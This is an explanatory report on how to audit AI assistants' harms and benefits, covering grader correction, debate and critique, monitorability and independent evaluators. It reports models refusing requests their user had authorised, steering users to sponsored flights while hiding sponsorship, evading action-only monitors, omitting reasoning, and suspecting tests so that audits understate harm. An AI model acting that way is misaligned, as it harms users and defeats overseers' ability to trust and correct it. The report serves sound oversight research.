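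The team can weight the sampled conversations only if it knows each conversation's chance of being picked. Transluce, a research organisation, trains "investigator" models to search for situations in which a model behaves badly. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes one that got a model to encourage self-harm in a simulated user with depression. The search shows that the failure can happen, but Schwettmann points out that it doesn't show how likely such a situation is in real use. Estimating that likelihood requires real conversations or a realistic simulation of users.

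### Harms that no single conversation shows

Some harms are spread over many conversations that each look fine. A user might turn to an assistant every evening for two months, in 60 conversations, and gradually stop calling friends. If the team reads a random 0.16% of all conversations, the chance that it reads at least two of those 60 is about 0.4%.

Sampling users instead of conversations solves this. In the same day's work, the team could read the full histories of about 267 such users. The rule of three then applies to users, so if none of the histories shows the harm, it affects under about 1.1% of users. The sample is much smaller, though, and someone has to be allowed to read two months of a person's private conversations.

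Checking samples by hand and the rest with AI doesn't help when the harm comes from many people's conversations combined. Suppose an assistant advises most of a city's landlords to raise rents by 8%. The advice to each landlord is defensible, but the combined effect on tenants is close to that of a cartel. A reviewer would have to tally the recommendations across all landlords to see it. In a 2026 post about oversight research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor names identifying diffuse patterns as one of the neglected areas.

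### Correcting an AI grader with human labels

An AI grader can score every conversation, which removes nearly all sampling error but not the grader's own mistakes. If a grader misses 40% of harmful conversations, it will miss about 40% of them whether it scores a thousand conversations or a billion.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare methods for combining a large set that only the grader has scored with a small random set that people have also labelled. One of these, prediction-powered inference, uses the small set to measure the grader's average error and then removes it:

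estimate = grader's average over all cases + average of (human label − grader's score) over the labelled cases.

Suppose a grader scores a million conversations and marks 2.0% as harmful. People label a random 1,000 of the same kind, with these results.

| | Person: harmful | Person: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Grader: harmless | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

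The grader missed ten harmful conversations and wrongly flagged five harmless ones, so its rate is too low by (10 − 5) / 1,000, or 0.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 2.0% + 0.5% = 2.5%.

The variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, has one part for each set of data:

variance = p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m.

Here p is the grader's rate, n the number of conversations it scored, m the number that people labelled, d the share of labelled conversations on which person and grader disagree, and b the correction. This gives

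0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000,000 + (0.015 − 0.005²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00000002 + 0.00001498 = 0.000015.

The square root is 0.39 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 2.5% ± 0.76.

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 2.0% | 1.97% to 2.03% |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 2.5% | 1.5% to 3.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.5% | 1.4% to 3.6% |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 2.5% | 1.7% to 3.3% |

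The grader alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is wrong. Combining the two sets helps modestly, giving the same precision as about 1,630 human labels without a grader. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the thousand human labels, so having the grader score ten million conversations instead of one million would make no noticeable difference. A more accurate grader would narrow the interval. If it had missed five harmful conversations and raised no false alarms, the interval would have been about 2.1% to 2.9%, which would take nearly 4,900 human labels without a grader.

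The grader improves the estimate by showing whether the labelled sample was typical. In the example it was, since the grader marked 2.0% of both sets as harmful. If it had marked 3.0% of the labelled conversations, the team would know that its reviewers had received an unusually bad batch by chance, and the formula would lower the estimate accordingly.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, an older method from medical testing, works from the grader's two error rates. With q₁ the share of harmful conversations it catches and q₀ the share of harmless ones it passes, the corrected rate is

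(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, q₁ is estimated from only 25 harmful conversations, so the interval is even wider than with the human labels alone. Chen and Lu's team proves that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate always has the smaller variance. The older method is still useful when the labels come from a different mix of conversations, such as last month's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this kind of estimate can stay unbiased under such a shift if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets of conversations.

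A poor grader can make the prediction-powered estimate less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, this would happen if the person and the grader disagreed on more than about 2.4% of conversations. A refined version multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight between 0 (ignoring the grader) and 1 (trusting it fully), and uses the labelled data to choose the weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74.

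If a team can't get a random labelled sample, it should make a weaker claim. For example, the UK institute AISI used an AI monitor to look for attempts by models to cheat in its tests. It adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, checked it against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and reported the resulting count as a lower bound.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If people misjudge the conversations, the formula estimates how often people would call a conversation harmful rather than how often conversations are harmful.

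Suppose 4% of the million conversations are really harmful, and the reviewers miss 15 of the 40 in their sample of 1,000. The estimate is still 2.5%, and its interval of 1.7% to 3.3% excludes the true 4%. With 100,000 labels of the same quality, the interval would shrink to about 2.4% to 2.6%, so the extra labels would make the team more confident in a wrong estimate.

A better grader doesn't help here either. A grader that found all 40 harmful conversations with no false alarms would give the correct rate of 4.0%, but the reviewers would reject 15 of its findings, and the formula would subtract 1.5 points, returning the estimate to 2.5%. If a grader had learned from human approval to overlook the same harm that people do, it would agree with the reviewers on every conversation and the correction would be zero. That agreement would look like strong evidence that the grader works, even though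 both had missed the same harm.

An auditor can test reviewers by planting known failures among the conversations they read. If they catch 62.5% of the planted ones and raise no false alarms, the corrected rate is

2.5% / 0.625 = 4.0%.

This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as the real ones. That is difficult to arrange for a system trained on human approval, because its remaining failures tend to be the ones people miss.

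The correct answers to some questions become known later. A hospital may know within a month whether a headache was caused by a haemorrhage, so a team could follow up 1,000 users and use their diagnoses as labels. The team could then check whether the advice was right, but it would still need a comparison group to tell whether the advice left users better off.

### Helping a weaker judge

If reviewers are wrong because the work is beyond them, the remaining option is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people, or weaker models standing in for them, judge work they couldn't judge unaided. The main methods all try to replace a hard judgement with an easier one.

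With **critique**, a second model, the critic, looks for flaws in an answer and points them out. The judge can then check whether line 1,140 of a 2,000-line program fails when the input is empty, instead of searching the whole program for bugs. The judge has to check each reported flaw because critics can invent problems.

In **debate**, two models argue for different answers and the judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can keep challenging the weakest step until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. This can fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument of 200 steps with one subtle error. The honest debater may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to find the error, leaving the judge to weigh a detailed argument against a bare denial. Theorists have proposed versions of debate to deal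 with such obfuscated arguments.

The third approach is to **break the task into parts**. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as splitting a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise, then recombining the answers. In iterated amplification, the combined answers become training data for a stronger model. In recursive reward modelling, trained graders help people judge the work that trains the next grader. But small errors add up. If a judge is right about each of 100 parts 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checking each part separately can also miss errors in how the parts fit together. For example, a business plan can have a sound sales forecast and a sound budget that assume different opening dates.

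*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step grading, and concludes that it's too early to rank them for agents in real use. Step-by-step grading has the best results, but these come mainly from mathematics and programming. It's often possible to check a single step in those fields, but there is no such check for a step of career advice.

### What the experiments have found

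Many tests of debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate's advantage in these experiments comes partly from making the consultant defend wrong answers, which a company's assistant isn't usually told to do.

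Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its answer. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the answer right or wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known solutions. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

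| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. Approving wrong answers is the error that matters most in training, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

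In the three pairs that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the objections instead of checking them. A developer can test for both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit without further exchanges.

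Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The study used only tasks with definite answers and only models as judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges overcome their prior beliefs, while results for weaker models were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). If this holds up, experiments that use weak models in place of people may underestimate how much debate helps people, and developers can't assume that debate will help a weak AI judge the way it helps a human one.

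A less adversarial method may suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judge was on average 6.3 percentage points more accurate with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Apparently, the stronger judges could learn from the conflict itself. These results come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

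All of this concerns a fixed gap in ability between judge and system, and the gap may grow. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system got stronger. One response is a chain in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. The chain works only if every link works, so if each of four links works 90% of the time, independently, the chain works 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

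### Graders that make the same mistakes

Critique, debate and chains of graders all rely on one model catching what another misses. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful conversations. If their misses are unrelated, about 10 conversations will get past both. If the second grader misses 60% of whatever the first misses, 60 will.

The graders' own verdicts won't reveal this. In the second case, each finds 900 of the 1,000 and they agree on 860, so together they find 940. An auditor who assumed that their misses were unrelated would estimate the total as

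900 × 900 / 860 ≈ 942,

and conclude that only two had escaped.

Overlap is likely, because LLM graders share known habits, such as favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers like their own. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that LLMs tend to give similar judgements and avoid extreme scores. The two graders in the first Kenyan study may both have preferred notes that an LLM had helped to shape. People can also miss the same things as a model. For example, the testers of Claude Code did worse on the commands that the automated check missed.

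The size of the overlap will depend on the graders and the task. Taylor's post lists a research priority of finding out which monitoring methods tend to fail together. A developer can measure the overlap between two of its own graders by counting the harmful conversations that both missed in a sample labelled by people or, better, labelled using later events. The sample has to be large. The 1,000 labels in the example contained only ten misses, too few to show how often a second grader would miss the same ones. Using models from different companies probably reduces the overlap, but those models are trained on much of the same text and on similar human judgements.

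### Signals that are getting weaker

An AI monitor can read an agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works (its chain of thought), or both. The reasoning can reveal things that the actions don't. For example, if a shopping agent buys a more expensive product, the purchase may look reasonable, but the reasoning might show that the agent never compared prices.

In *Loss of Oversight*, published by AISI in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues asked how long such signals will last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They found that current methods largely work on today's systems but depend on features of those systems that developers could lose without meaning to. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen.

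| What overseers examine | State of the method, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The most informative signal, but under significant pressure |
| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight, not sufficient by itself |
| Behaviour in tests | Under threat as models learn to recognise tests |
| The model's internal activity | Promising, but not yet mature enough to replace the others |
| Training models to be open about what they do | Mostly at an early stage |

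These were predictions, and the experts disagreed about some of them, including whether monitoring actions will be enough to prevent harm. In December the institute followed up with measurements. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Among the main results, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes them in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, are better at omitting things from that reasoning when told to, and more often avoid detection by a monitor that sees only their actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

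Models in these tests were following instructions to hide or escape, so the results show what they can do, not how often they do it unprompted. A weaker monitor widens the interval around a prediction-powered estimate of the rate of harm, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the human labels used to correct it are right. There is no such correction when someone relies on the monitor to stop harm as it happens.

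The May report recommends keeping the most informative signals out of training, so that a model doesn't learn to make its reasoning look good. It also recommends having signals that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons, and logs detailed enough to investigate an incident.

### Proofs that cover every input

Developers can prove some properties of software instead of relying on samples or graders. They state the property in a formal language and supply a proof, which a small program called a proof checker verifies step by step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits LLMs well because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. People have to trust the checker, which is short and has been studied closely, but they don't have to trust the model or read the proof.

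In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published the largest demonstration of this so far in ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. The team turned the expected results of 239 of these tests into formal statements. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

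Each proof shows that a test program built from the library will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes, including one chosen by an attacker. Testing can't show that. If a program handles a million random inputs without crashing, the rule of three puts its failure rate below three in a million, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that causes a failure.

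The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out crashes in parts of a library that the tests don't reach, or other kinds of bug, so a library that computes the wrong answer without crashing would pass.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways a valid proof can mislead. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but their examples come from published research.

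- **The model may not match the program.** When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of a widely used database's method for keeping copies in step, it produced more or less the textbook version of the algorithm. The description passed every check and had little to do with the actual code.
- **The statement may not mean what people think it means.** A tool had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) It added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true of nothing, and therefore provable.

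Using AI to check the statements only partly solves this problem. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty statements. Anthropic and Theorem reduced both risks by working from the compiled code itself and from existing tests. They have also published selected materials and invited others to verify the work. Someone still has to read the 239 statements and decide whether they are worth proving, but that is far less work than reading 123 libraries.

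Parts of what an AI assistant does could have guarantees like this. A developer might prove that a medication tool never displays a dose above a fixed maximum, or that a shopping agent can't spend more than its user's limit. These proofs cover only what the software does, so a patient could still take a permitted dose of the wrong drug. Proving that the user is better off would mean comparing their life with how it would otherwise have gone. That would require a definition of "better off" and a model of the user's body, job, friends and luck, both with the assistant and without it. Even then, the proof would hold only for the people in the model.

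## What an independent audit of benefit requires

A developer can run a careful trial of its own assistant and report the result honestly, but readers can't tell whether it also ran other trials and didn't publish them. An independent audit should remove that doubt. The developer must not control the auditor or be able to stop it from publishing, and the auditor must have enough access to find the claim false. To test a claim like "this assistant improves users' lives", the auditor mostly needs access to the users and information about what happens to them, rather than to the inside of the model.

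### What the auditor needs, and who has it

| Requirement | Who holds it today | The least an auditor should accept |
|---|---|---|
| A claim precise enough to be false | Usually nobody, since developers choose what to promise | A signed sentence naming the outcome, the people, the comparison and the date |
| A known model version | The developer, unless the model's weights are public | A log of every update during the audit |
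| Power to decide who gets the system | The developer, or a school, clinic or employer that buys it | A random draw that the auditor carries out |
| Outcome data linked to that draw | Schools, hospitals, lenders, employers and the users themselves | Outcomes for nearly everyone in the draw, with their consent |
| Funding that doesn't depend on the verdict | Developers, donors and governments | The whole fee set aside before anyone sees a result |
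| A right to publish | Whoever the contract names, often with cuts by the developer | No cuts to the effect, the sample size or the missing data |

Developers rarely make testable claims about how their systems benefit users. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a project for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four sets of terms put most of the risk of relying on the output on the user, and none accepted a duty to act in the user's interest. Greenwood considers this ordinary commercial caution, but notes that makers of legal software often accept such duties because law firms need them to. An auditor can write and test its own claim about an assistant, but the developer can then reply that it never promised that benefit.

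An audit can link use to outcomes with very little data, which helps protect users' privacy. Suppose a school gives each consenting student a random code and keeps the list of names. The auditor picks half the codes at random, and students with those codes can use them to open accounts with an AI tutor. At the end of term, the school sends the auditor an exam score for each code. The codes and scores are enough for an intention-to-treat comparison, so nobody has to read a conversation. If the auditor also wants to estimate the effect on compliers, the developer can report which codes opened an account. Students have to consent before they learn which group they are in, because otherwise those who got the tutor might be more willing to share their scores.

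A fixed fee stops a developer from paying more for a favourable result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. A regulator or a group of buyers could solve this by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. Large buyers are also well placed to get an audit done. A school system about to order 50,000 licences already holds the exam scores, can choose at random which schools start first, and can make publication of the results a condition of the sale.

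### Assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how outside auditors could check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models. They want auditors to have secure access to staff and to non-public information, including model internals, training processes and governance records. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company.

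| Level | What the audit provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited look at particular systems, relying heavily on what the company supplies | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
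| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit could reach the top level without providing any evidence of benefit, because the proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A company could manage all four well and still sell a product that doesn't help its users.

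A trial of benefit may also require less trust in the developer than a safety audit does. If the auditor assigns participants to groups and a school supplies the outcome data, the developer cannot alter either. It could still cheat by giving participants a better model than its other customers get. The auditor can make that difficult by not telling the developer which of its new users are in the trial.

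Several of the proposal's rules would suit an audit of benefit unchanged. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving to or from the industry. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically if those conditions changed. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

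### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest that outsiders have come to this kind of access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has provided equipment, workspace and internal tools, and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication.

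Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They used some fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

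Access to private information changed what METR could conclude. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

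Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check it. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where marked in the text.

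An audit of benefit should need much less secrecy. If an AI tutor cuts exam failures from 12% to 10%, a rival can't learn how to build one from that figure. The contract can therefore let a developer remove technical details but not change the results.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before METR took a less favourable view of the early-warning threshold than Anthropic had. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's February report, and in May METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version to match the updated review. This is reasonable evidence that METR is willing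 to disagree with Anthropic. It doesn't answer the objection about authority, since METR can keep disagreeing only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

### OpenAI's assessors and European compliance audits

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduces four outside assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

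OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limited its work, which is an important right.

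Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An AI assistant is covered only if the European Commission designates it. The auditor can't take a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. It checks whether the company has met its legal duties, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being. A company that assesses these risks properly can pass even if nobody has measured whether its users are better off.

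While the Act was still a proposal, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the few* (2021) that a few very large platforms might capture the auditors meant to check them. A ban on fees that depend on the verdict only partly addresses this risk, because the platform still chooses its next auditor.

The table compares these arrangements. The details for Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

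| Arrangement | What it examines | Time | Who can cut the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | The pace of AI research | 11 weeks | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | 4 months | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | 6 weeks | OpenAI |
| Digital Services Act audits | Whether the platform met its legal duties | At least once a year | The platform |

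None of them measures benefit to users, and more access of the same kind wouldn't change that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for working inside a company because some dangers arise during internal use, long before there is a product to test. An auditor of benefit instead needs the finished product as customers get it, and must follow those customers for months.

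Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) suggests that embedded evaluators could give the public a better account of benefits as well as risks. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. But they plan to test models, their alignment and their safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so a finding that deployment did customers no good would conflict with its business interests.

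### A measure built by the company it measures

OpenAI has gone further than most developers towards measuring an outcome. Its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford, is the tool under study in the trial with nearly 20,000 Estonian students. OpenAI lists five parts:

- instructions that change how the model teaches
- classifiers that pick out "learning moments" in conversations, with identifying details removed
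- graders that score each moment by whether the student met their objective and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice
- graders that track the same student's persistence, engagement and study strategies over time
- established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, written by third parties and delivered through ChatGPT.

There is a good case for letting OpenAI build this suite. It has the conversations, which no outsider could collect on this scale, and it can change the product if students aren't learning. Outside academics are involved, and the suite can include exam scores and classroom observations where schools provide them. OpenAI also plans to release the suite, which would let others use it and look for flaws.

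The main objection is that OpenAI wants to use the results to improve its models. Suppose the graders reward hints more than direct answers, and OpenAI adjusts the model until its score rises from 60 to 80. Students may now be learning more, or the model may be giving hints to students who needed an explanation. The graders can't tell which has happened, because OpenAI has optimised the model for what they reward.

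The graders also score conversations with ChatGPT, which students in a control group without it don't have. Their scores can show that one version of the product follows good teaching practice more closely than another, but not that students learn more with ChatGPT than without it. Exam scores can show that, because both groups sit the exam.

The suite is therefore useful for developing a product but, by itself, a poor basis for judging it. The Estonian trial could provide a sound basis if the main outcome were an exam that OpenAI had not used for training, and if Tartu and Stanford were free to publish whatever they found. OpenAI said in its announcement that it will publish findings alongside its partners, but did not say whether they can publish without its agreement.

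### Planted test cases

Outsiders can test some claims without a developer's permission by posing as users. They invent a case in which they know what would be best for the user and see what the assistant recommends.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, did this with 23 models. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that had sponsorship deals with some airlines. It could offer the user a sponsored flight or a similar one for little more than half the price. Most models recommended the sponsored flight more often than not, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

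In a planted case like this, the researchers know the counterfactual because they know what the other flight costs. If the two flights cost $600 and $1,100, someone who always followed Grok's recommendation would overpay by an average of 0.83 × $500 = $415. In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic had to run the market several times to find out how much a weaker negotiator cost its user.

The models didn't lie about the flights, but when a user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored alternative about 94% of the time. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests often helped, but even then, the rate at which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight was often above 90%.

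Because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, the study shows what could happen if a travel site tried to treat its customers this way, but not whether any real site does.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tried to reproduce the original study's results but could not access all the same models, a problem any auditor would face. Of the study's four OpenAI models, they could still use only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, well below the rate the original results implied. They think this is because the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions, and OpenAI had changed the version since the original study.

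The published description also left out details that mattered. In the first replication attempt, the AI grader used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original implied about 65%. Another mistake, letting the grader see the model's private reasoning, cut the measured rate of hidden sponsorship from about 96% to 3%. An auditor should therefore publish the code and the raw answers along with the result. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, also says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

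Greenwood's test covers a wider range of disloyal behaviour. An AI agent receives a contract setting out its duties to the user, along with the user's spending limits and preferences, and must then handle 47 invented situations. Automatic checks establish, for example, whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a purchase. An AI grader then judges the whole response.

GPT-4o mini satisfied the grader in 33 of 40 consumer situations and all 7 business ones. It sometimes failed by being too cautious and refusing requests that the user had authorised. It passed every check for whether a seller's payments swayed it, but only three situations involved such payments. Even if those three had been a random sample of real conflicts, a failure rate of up to 63% would be plausible (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Greenwood acknowledges that the situations are hand-picked and that the model was a stand-in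 for a real product.

Planted cases work best for advice with a right answer to look up, such as a price. They reveal little about an assistant's effect over months. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that finding no unacceptable response in a sample isn't evidence that a system is safe for sustained use. Showing that it is safe requires a study that follows users over time.

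### When the system suspects a test

A planted case is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it was sure or acted differently because of it. All the cases were tests, so a model that raised the possibility in every conversation would score 100%, even if it couldn't tell a test from real use. The cases were tests of alignment, which may be easier to recognise as tests than an ordinary question about flights.

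If suspicion does change behaviour, the effect on an audit can be large. Suppose an assistant pushes a sponsored product on 40% of users in normal use but only 5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of the staged cases, the auditor will measure

0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 40% = 6.4%.

If it also suspects 10% of real conversations, the true rate is

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 40% = 36.5%.

Running more staged cases would only make the auditor more confident in the 6.4%. A failure in a staged case is still good evidence, since it happened even though the model may have detected the test, but a clean result is much weaker evidence.

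Auditors can make planted cases more realistic by using ordinary accounts and copying the wording of real requests. Studying real users is better, and auditors can do this without the developer's help by using a browser extension. Zhao and colleagues used one to block AI services in their deactivation experiment, but an extension can also change how an assistant responds. Maier, Sopa and colleagues found that asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten openly available models. An extension could add that request for a random half of volunteers whenever they shop for something, and researchers could then compare what the two groups paid.

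Such an experiment takes place in people's real lives, so the model has no staged case to detect. But it leaves out anyone who uses the assistant through a phone app, and volunteers who install an extension may not be typical. The researchers can't hold the model's version fixed. They also can't test whether changes the developer controls, such as a new version, are improvements.

### A sample protocol

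The example below uses an invented budgeting assistant with two million subscribers. Its developer signs this claim: "Among adults who are behind on a bill, the share with a bill more than 60 days overdue six months later will be at least 3 percentage points lower if we offer them the assistant than if we don't."

1. **Registration (month 0).** The auditor publishes the claim and the analysis plan in a public registry. The developer pays the whole fee into an account it can't take back. The auditor also deposits a sealed list of extra outcomes, such as skipped meals, so that the developer can't optimise the assistant for them.
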